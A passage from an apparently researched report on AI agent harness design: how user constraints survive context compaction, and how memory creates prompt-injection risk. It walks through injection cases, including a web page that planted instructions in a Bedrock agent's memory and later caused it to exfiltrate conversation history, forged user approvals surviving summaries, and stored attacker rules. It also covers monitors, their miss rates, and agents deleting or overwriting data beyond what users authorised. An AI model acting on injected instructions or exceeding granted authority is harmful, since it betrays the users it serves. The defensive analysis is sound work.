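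### Implicit and withdrawn constraints

The extractor's prompt says to keep an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. This keeps one-off requests from filling the register, but it also excludes much of what users imply without stating. For example, a user who mentions that an airline still owes them a refund hasn't told the assistant to keep the airline's emails, but a sensible assistant would keep them. Chen's pinning has the same limitation because it needs a rule that the harness can quote.

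Even the explicit instruction in the inbox example might not qualify, because the prompt excludes instructions that concern only the current task, and "don't act until I tell you to" could easily look like one. Wang and colleagues don't report trying the extractor on their rebuilt inbox.

The procedure adds constraints to the register but has no step for removing those the user withdraws. If the user approves the list of deletions, "don't act until told" stays on the register. If a later summary drops the approval, the assistant will probably ask for it again, which is only a nuisance.

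An outdated entry is more dangerous when it is a permission. One of the 15 test constraints tells the assistant to run commands without asking for confirmation. If the user later writes "check with me first from now on", the register should contain both instructions, and the model has to work out that the second replaces the first. If the user only writes "let's be careful with this folder", the extractor may add nothing, and the old permission returns after every compaction. Letting users see and edit the register would help with both problems.

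### Keeping the oldest messages

A simpler method is to exempt the start of the conversation from compaction. When Chen compared compaction methods, agents broke the rule 38% of the time if the harness kept only recent messages and 26% of the time if it wrote an ordinary summary. They never broke it when the harness kept the oldest turn as well as the latest ones. This worked because the rule was in the oldest turn, so it would not protect a constraint that the user adds halfway through a job.

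Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept the system message, the original task and at least the last two turns word for word. Their preferred method replaces bulky tool results between these with placeholders, and summarises the oldest part of that middle section only if the context is still too long. Across four models and two coding benchmarks, it had the lowest average cost of the compaction methods tested and a similar success rate. The researchers didn't measure whether side constraints survived compaction.

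Saving the removed text where the agent can look it up is much less useful. Fan and colleagues gave agents a tool for recovering cleared results, but in 36 of 64 experimental settings no agent used it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and included its location in the summary. Scores didn't improve, and on the research papers GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These experiments measured task success, but the method is likely to help even less with constraints, since an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to search for it.

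Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file after compaction. But rules in a subfolder's instruction file, or rules limited to certain paths, enter the message history when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them away with the rest of that history. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must survive compaction to the main file.

### Task lists the agent rereads

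Many coding agents keep a written list of steps. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the agent updates this list with a tool. The harness adds the current version to the model's input at every turn but doesn't store it in the history, so compaction doesn't affect it.

The list most helped the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, which solved 25% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with the list and 14% without it. The improvement came mainly from the model giving up less often before editing anything. For the two strongest models, the list cut costs on that benchmark by about 30% but slightly lowered the success rate. None of the four models tested was a leading commercial model.

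*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents whose harness gave them a plan to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Reinserting the plan every five steps made the agents follow it more closely and succeed more often. But agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and even sensible extra steps could lower success if they didn't fit how the model normally worked.

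Some harnesses send a reminder only when the agent seems to be going wrong, for example when it tries to finish with items still on its list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that agents followed these reminders noticeably more often when they arrived as user messages than as system messages. But the user didn't write these messages, so the user role becomes a less reliable sign of what the user wants.

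A task list mostly records what to do next, so it helps an agent remember its goal better than the limits the user set. If the email assistant's list reads "review inbox, delete promotions", rereading it at every step reinforces the wrong task. The list would need "wait for the user's approval" between those two steps.

### Checking each action against the request

Instead of reminding the agent, a harness can compare each action with what the user asked for. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, proposed an early version. A language model extracts the user's tasks from their messages. For every later instruction or tool call *e*, it scores how much *e* contributes to each user task *t*, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores:

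*S*(*e*) = Σₜ *s*(*e*, *t*)

If the total is 0, Task Shield blocks the tool call or flags the instruction, and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.7% to 2.1%. It also raised the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack from 50% to 70%.

Because the threshold is zero, this test works well for detecting unrelated actions but poorly for enforcing side constraints. In the inbox example, deleting a newsletter might score 0.4 for "suggest which messages to delete" and 0 for "don't act until told". The total of 0.4 is above the threshold, so the deletion would go through.

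*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a stricter check. It infers from the request what the user has authorised, then checks each tool call's action, target and constraints against that scope. A deletion that served the goal could therefore still fail for breaking a constraint. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict which tools it might need next. If the agent picks a tool it didn't predict, ActGuard looks for the text that prompted the choice, masks it if it proves malicious, and has the agent choose again. ActGuard seems less suited to the inbox problem, because an agent cleaning up an inbox could plausibly predict that it will need a delete tool.

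A harmful action can pass even a strict alignment check if the agent has the facts wrong. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) discusses an agent that installs software because of a false claim it has read. The installation serves the user's stated goal, so it would pass the check.

Anthropic uses such a check in Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode", a second model reviews the riskier actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, where an attacker's text would be, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also reviews tasks that the agent hands to a sub-agent, because inside the sub-agent those tasks look like the user's instructions.

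In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated a loosely related approval as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared version history.

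The reviewing model can also lose the user's instructions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that if a user sets a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", compaction may remove the message and the limit with it. Anthropic recommends using a permission rule to guarantee that a limit stays in force.

### Enforcing a rule in software

Anthropic explains that permission rules work differently because Claude Code, not the model, enforces them. If a call matches an "ask" rule, Claude Code asks the user to confirm before running it. A "deny" rule blocks matching calls or, if it names a whole tool, removes that tool from the model's context. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

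For the inbox, an ask rule on the delete tool would be enough. When the assistant tried to delete something, the harness would hold the call, show the user the emails and wait for confirmation. This would work even if the summary had dropped the instruction, the model had failed to follow it, or an email had led the model to override it. The delete tool in Wang and colleagues' rebuilt inbox had no such step. If it had, all 30 sessions with unauthorised deletions would have produced a confirmation request instead.

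*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a general case for this approach, arguing for enforcing safety at the point where the agent acts. Whether an action is safe depends on whether the user granted the authority it uses, and training can't build that information into a model in advance.

Software rules cover only what somebody has thought to write down. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a deny list can't block a command it doesn't match. If the assistant can also run shell commands or move messages to a folder that empties itself, it can still delete messages despite a rule on the delete tool. Many constraints also have no software equivalent. A program can recognise a deletion, but it can't judge whether a reply is too blunt for an old client.

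### When to stop and ask

An agent that can't find its instructions should first have the harness restore them from the log, which requires nothing from the user. If that fails, it can continue with work that is easy to undo, such as reading and sorting. It should ask the user before doing anything irreversible, or when it has a record of an approval but not of what the approval covered.

Users can't always rely on the model to ask for confirmation when it should, because a summary that omits a constraint can look complete. Since the harness compacts the history, it could require the user to confirm the first irreversible action after each compaction, whether or not the model detects a problem.

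Each question interrupts the user, and an agent working overnight may sit idle until morning waiting for an answer. Users also stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects.

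A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is one the user doesn't want, *q* is the chance that the user notices, *L* is the cost of the mistake and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a wrongful deletion takes five hours to repair and a question takes one minute to answer. If the user always notices, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 300. If the user notices 5% of the time, asking only pays off above 1 in 15.

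So an agent should save its questions for decisions that matter and put them in a form that people will read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. The email assistant should present one list of 212 messages for approval rather than ask 212 times.

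## The conflict between memory for coherence and memory for security

To finish clearing an inbox, the email assistant has to remember which messages it has reviewed and why it kept some of them. But before each later action, it rereads whatever it remembers, including anything an attacker wrote.

Developers therefore want an agent's memory to keep whatever helps the work continue, wherever it came from, for *coherence*, but to keep only what came from a trusted source, for *security*. Memory here means both the context of the current job and anything the agent saves for later ones. In describing how it protects memory in its Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2026) notes that lasting knowledge makes agents better at their work but also lets an attacker plant text that influences them after the original context is gone.

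### Where the aims agree and where they conflict

Coherence and security both favour keeping the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not act until told. For coherence, the assistant needs the instruction to know what the job is. For security, the instruction is worth keeping because it comes from the person entitled to set the job. Pinning it or adding it to a constraint register serves both aims.

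The emails are harder to handle. For coherence, the assistant should remember the date in the airline's message about an upcoming flight, because that date is its reason not to delete the message. But for security, it should forget the message, because a third party wrote it. Another email might contain both an invoice the user needs and an injection. Both enter the context through the same tool call and under the same role, so a harness that keeps or drops whole tool results must keep both or drop both.

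Keeping the facts and discarding the instructions would solve only part of the problem, because attackers can also lie. An email that falsely reports an old invoice as paid contains no instruction, but it could get the real invoice onto the deletion list.

An agent that keeps everything in its context is less secure because it also keeps injected instructions. Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo. In tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 61% of the time when the agent met them in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. The researchers attribute this to early injections staying in the context. But an agent that meets an injection in its last round has hardly any steps left in which to act on it, so persistence may explain only part of the difference.

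### How an injection outlives the page it came from

Within one job, an injection lasts until the harness drops it, but long-term memory can carry it into later sessions. According to *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), stored text affects a later session only if it survives the first one, for example in a memory, a file or a database, and the later session reads it. The agent has to look up some stored text, but harnesses load some of it automatically. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw load certain instruction files at the start of a session, and that the agents can edit these files.

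In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, demonstrated from start to finish how a web page can influence an agent's later sessions. The demonstration used a travel assistant built on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service with memory turned on. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can set the service to keep these summaries for up to a year.

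In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained an injection aimed at the summarising model. The assistant answered normally, so the user saw nothing wrong. But the summary included the attacker's instructions, and in a later session the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. The instructions had entered the first session as part of a tool result but returned in the later session with the authority of the system message.

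This was a single demonstration with no measured success rate, and the researchers had left Amazon's optional guardrails off. Amazon told Unit 42 that turning on the guardrail against prompt attacks provides effective protection.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stored injection changes later work. In the first session, an agent encountered a rule from someone with no authority to set it. If the rule entered the agent's memory, the researchers removed the original text and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. In one example, a note changes the company the agent should name as recipient in future expense summaries. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent produces a complete one but names the wrong recipient.

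Across four combinations of agent and model, rules stored from outside content changed 59% to 76% of the later decisions they targeted. In an average of 56% of cases, the agent followed the attacker's rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of trouble, such as looping or contradicting itself. A user who checked only that the work was finished would miss these cases.

These rates apply only once a rule is in memory. The first session's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers could prompt it once more if it hadn't saved the rule, so the results don't show how often an agent would store an injection it came across during ordinary work.

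### How rewriting removes the source

An injection gains authority when a summary presents it as the user's wish. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) traced one cause of this to the harness rather than the model, after testing the summarising components of nine coding harnesses. Five, including Cline and OpenHands, turn the history into a single text before summarising it and mark who said what with plain-text labels, which a file or web page can imitate. When one did, a forged approval appeared in the summary as the user's own in 87% to 100% of runs.

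The other four harnesses, including Codex and Gemini CLI, give the summarising model separate messages, each with its role in a field that a file's contents can't change. The same attack never succeeded against them. The forged text often still appeared in their summaries, but as content from a document the agent had read, so the agent kept the information without giving the attacker the user's authority.

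Dabirsiaghi also tested the attack on one complete vulnerable harness, pi. After compaction, the agent ran the attacker's command in about half of the sessions, and never did so in matching sessions without the forged line. The other tests used prepared conversations, so they show how the summarising components behave, not how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

The harness can repair some of the damage because it still has the user's real messages. Software can compare them with every statement the summary attributes to the user, and relabel anything that doesn't match as unattributed. In Dabirsiaghi's test, this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. A rule in the summarising prompt against following injected instructions stopped only 13% to 25%.

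### When the memory really is the user's

Checking the source wouldn't prevent every harmful memory. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how seemingly harmless personal memories affected unrelated work. In one scenario, the agent remembers that its user skims novels, and then sets a tool to do a quick check instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

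The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios and ran each with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. Software then counted how many of the tool's critical settings had changed for the worse compared with the run without memories:

*r* = critical settings that got worse / all critical settings

Δ = *r*(trait memories) − *r*(neutral memories)

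If a tool has four critical settings, and the trait memories worsen two of them while the neutral ones worsen none, Δ is 0.5. Across eight models, *r* was between 0.38 and 0.83 with the trait memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with the neutral ones.

These figures describe a worst case, because another model had revised the scenarios over up to four attempts to make GPT-5.2's settings change as much as possible. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. Each test was a single call to a tool the researchers had chosen, so the study shows that memories can change how an agent uses a tool, but not that they change which tool it picks or derail a long task.

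Still, the result matters because these memories would pass any check of their source. The effect also appeared with three widely used memory frameworks, which often dropped the personal context of a remark and stored it as a general directive. A complaint about slow restaurants could become a general preference for speed. Agents therefore need to record what each memory applies to, as well as who it came from.

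Filtering out irrelevant memories can make the agent less useful because the filter may also remove relevant ones. One filter removed every misleading memory in the benchmark, where the personal memories and the professional tasks had nothing in common. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. These cases included indirect connections, such as a user's support for the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters to meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet.

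### Reading tool results in separate workers

Some designs protect an agent by limiting what it remembers. In AgentSys, a defence proposed by Wen and colleagues, the main agent never sees a raw tool result. Before each tool call, it declares which fields it wants back and the type of each. For an email, the fields might be the sender (text), the date (text) and whether the message needs a reply (true or false).

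The tool's output then goes to a temporary worker, a separate run of the model that fills in the fields. The worker receives the tool output, the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. Software passes the worker's answer back only if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The harness then discards the rest of the worker's context, including any injection that didn't get into a field.

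A worker may need to call more tools to fill in its fields. If a call could change something, such as by sending a message, a second model first compares it with the user's request. This model never receives the tool results, so an injection can't reach it directly. If it rejects the call, another step removes instruction-like text from the tool result, and the worker tries again.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, in per cent.

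| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| AgentSys | 64.4 | 52.9 | 0.8 |
| AgentSys, separate workers only | 56.1 | 52.6 | 2.2 |
| CaMeL | 30.0 | 33.4 | 0.0 |

Separate workers provided most of the protection, even without the checking model or the removal of instructions. A worker doesn't know the user's task, so it resembles the agent in the toy example whose task was deleted. AgentSys can tolerate a hijacked worker because the worker can affect the main agent only in a limited way.

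Coherence and security also conflicted less than they might have. Compared with the undefended agent, AgentSys completed about 29% more of the tasks that needed over three tool calls, though about 11% fewer of the shorter ones. Wen and colleagues think a shorter context helped the main agent stay focused on the user's objective. However, the protection required about four times as many tokens.

An attacker can still put text in a text field. When an automated search adapted the injections to AgentSys, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. The declared types also protect less than they seem to, because the software checks only that the answer is valid JSON and relies on the worker to follow them.

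The design can also lose information the main agent didn't request. If the assistant requests only the sender, the date and whether a message needs a reply, it won't learn that an old receipt is evidence in an open dispute. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the fields in advance is difficult for exploratory tasks.

### Dropping the user's request

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called context minimisation, which removes the user's request itself from the model's context. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to trick it into offering a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the query results without the malicious text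 in its context.

This is the opposite of pinning, but it addresses a different threat. It protects against injections in the user's own message, which the user may have written deliberately or pasted in without noticing. The model still reads the database's results, so this doesn't protect against injections in them.

The pattern works when a query can fully express the request. It would be a bad choice for the inbox, where a search for old newsletters captures part of the goal but not the instruction to wait. It also makes recovery harder, because if the query returns nothing useful, an agent that no longer has the request can't work out what else to try.

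Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the pattern for a customer service chatbot and two medical chatbots, but not for their email and calendar assistant. Users of the email assistant have nothing to gain by attacking it, because it can do only what they could do themselves. A developer should therefore decide whether the user's message is a likely source of attack before choosing to delete it.

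### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL (2025) is an agent design that keeps the user's request but stops tool results from changing the plan. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a complete program for the job. A second model, which has no tools, processes emails and other untrusted text when the program calls for it. Software runs the program, tracks the source of each value, and can block a tool call if its data came from a source that isn't allowed.

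For the inbox, the program could open each email, have the second model classify it, and show the user a list of suggested deletions. The program wouldn't contain a delete command, so no email could cause a deletion. This would also enforce the instruction to wait, if the planning model had understood it. A malicious email could still trick the second model into classifying it as worth keeping, because untrusted text can affect the plan's data and which of its existing branches the program follows.

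CaMeL's weakness is that its planning model has to anticipate everything the job may require. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had committed to a plan before seeing any data. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find records for the requested period and returned those for a nearby one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

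CaMeL can also lose track of sources when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a main agent could put text from a tool result into its instructions to a sub-agent, whose planning model then treated that text as the user's. Attacks still succeeded in 0.2% of cases for this reason, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. No attack succeeded after the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels and made the software refuse any instruction that contained text from a tool. The same separation would be useful in a memory that one session writes and another reads.

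### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Most of AgentDojo's tasks are easy for designs that fix the plan or the requested fields in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of what it finds. All 60 of the paper's own tasks require this, and each includes at least one outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

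CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the models tested. No attack succeeded either, but that means little when the agent can't do the tasks. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time. DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30% and kept attack success below 1%. Letting the agent revise its plan under supervision therefore restored some of its ability to complete tasks.

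The test probably exaggerates the downside for people who can answer questions, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation. AgentSys wasn't among the ten defences they tested, so its good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to tasks like these.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks also succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside content ("do what my landlord's email asks"). They succeed less often when the user specifies everything ("delete yesterday's message from the gym") or leaves only a detail to be found ("pay the amount on this bill"). A fixed plan is least useful when the action is left open, because the agent can't know what to do until it has read that content.

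For many email tasks, this conflict doesn't arise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's sequence of actions should rarely depend on what other people have written. Reviewing an inbox and listing suggestions takes the same steps whatever the emails say, but the steps for handling a landlord's request depend on what the landlord wrote.

### What to keep, and with what authority

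Instead of forgetting a piece of text, a harness can keep it but limit its authority. Wang and colleagues argue in *MemHarmBench* that someone who may supply information to an agent isn't necessarily entitled to set its rules. For example, an airline may tell the assistant when a flight leaves, but not what to do with other messages.

For this to work, the harness has to store the source separately from the text, as CaMeL does. A note in a summary that "an email asked for this" is better than nothing, but a model may ignore it because of role confusion. Microsoft recommends recording a memory's source before saving it, enforcing access rules outside the model, and checking each memory again for relevance and tampering before use. Microsoft doesn't report how well these measures work.

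There is no general solution for handling instructions in tool results when the task depends on following them. An agent making a purchase can't ignore a checkout page's request to log in, but it also can't safely obey everything on the page, which may include an advertiser's text. Asking the user to approve consequential steps is the safest fallback, though people approve most of the requests they see.

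| Content | For coherence | For security | Rule that serves both |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's goal | Keep it | Keep it, because the user may set it | Store the original request outside the compressible history and restore it unchanged |
| Side constraint | Keep it, though the work can continue without it | Keep it and enforce it outside the model | Keep the exact wording until the user withdraws it, and block forbidden actions in software where possible |
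| Approval | Keep it, so the agent doesn't ask twice | Keep it only if the user really gave it | Store it with its limits and a link to the user's message, and ask again if the link is missing |
| Fact from a tool | Keep it, with the reason it matters | Drop it, or keep only the fields the task needs | Keep it as data with its source, and confirm it independently before an irreversible action |
| Instruction in a tool result | Keep it if the task depends on it | Drop it | No general rule; record it as the source's request, and ask the user before any consequential step they didn't request |
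| Agent's own plan | Keep it, with the reasoning behind it | Distrust any step that began in a tool result | Link each step to the user's request or to a finding, and recheck steps that have no link to the request |
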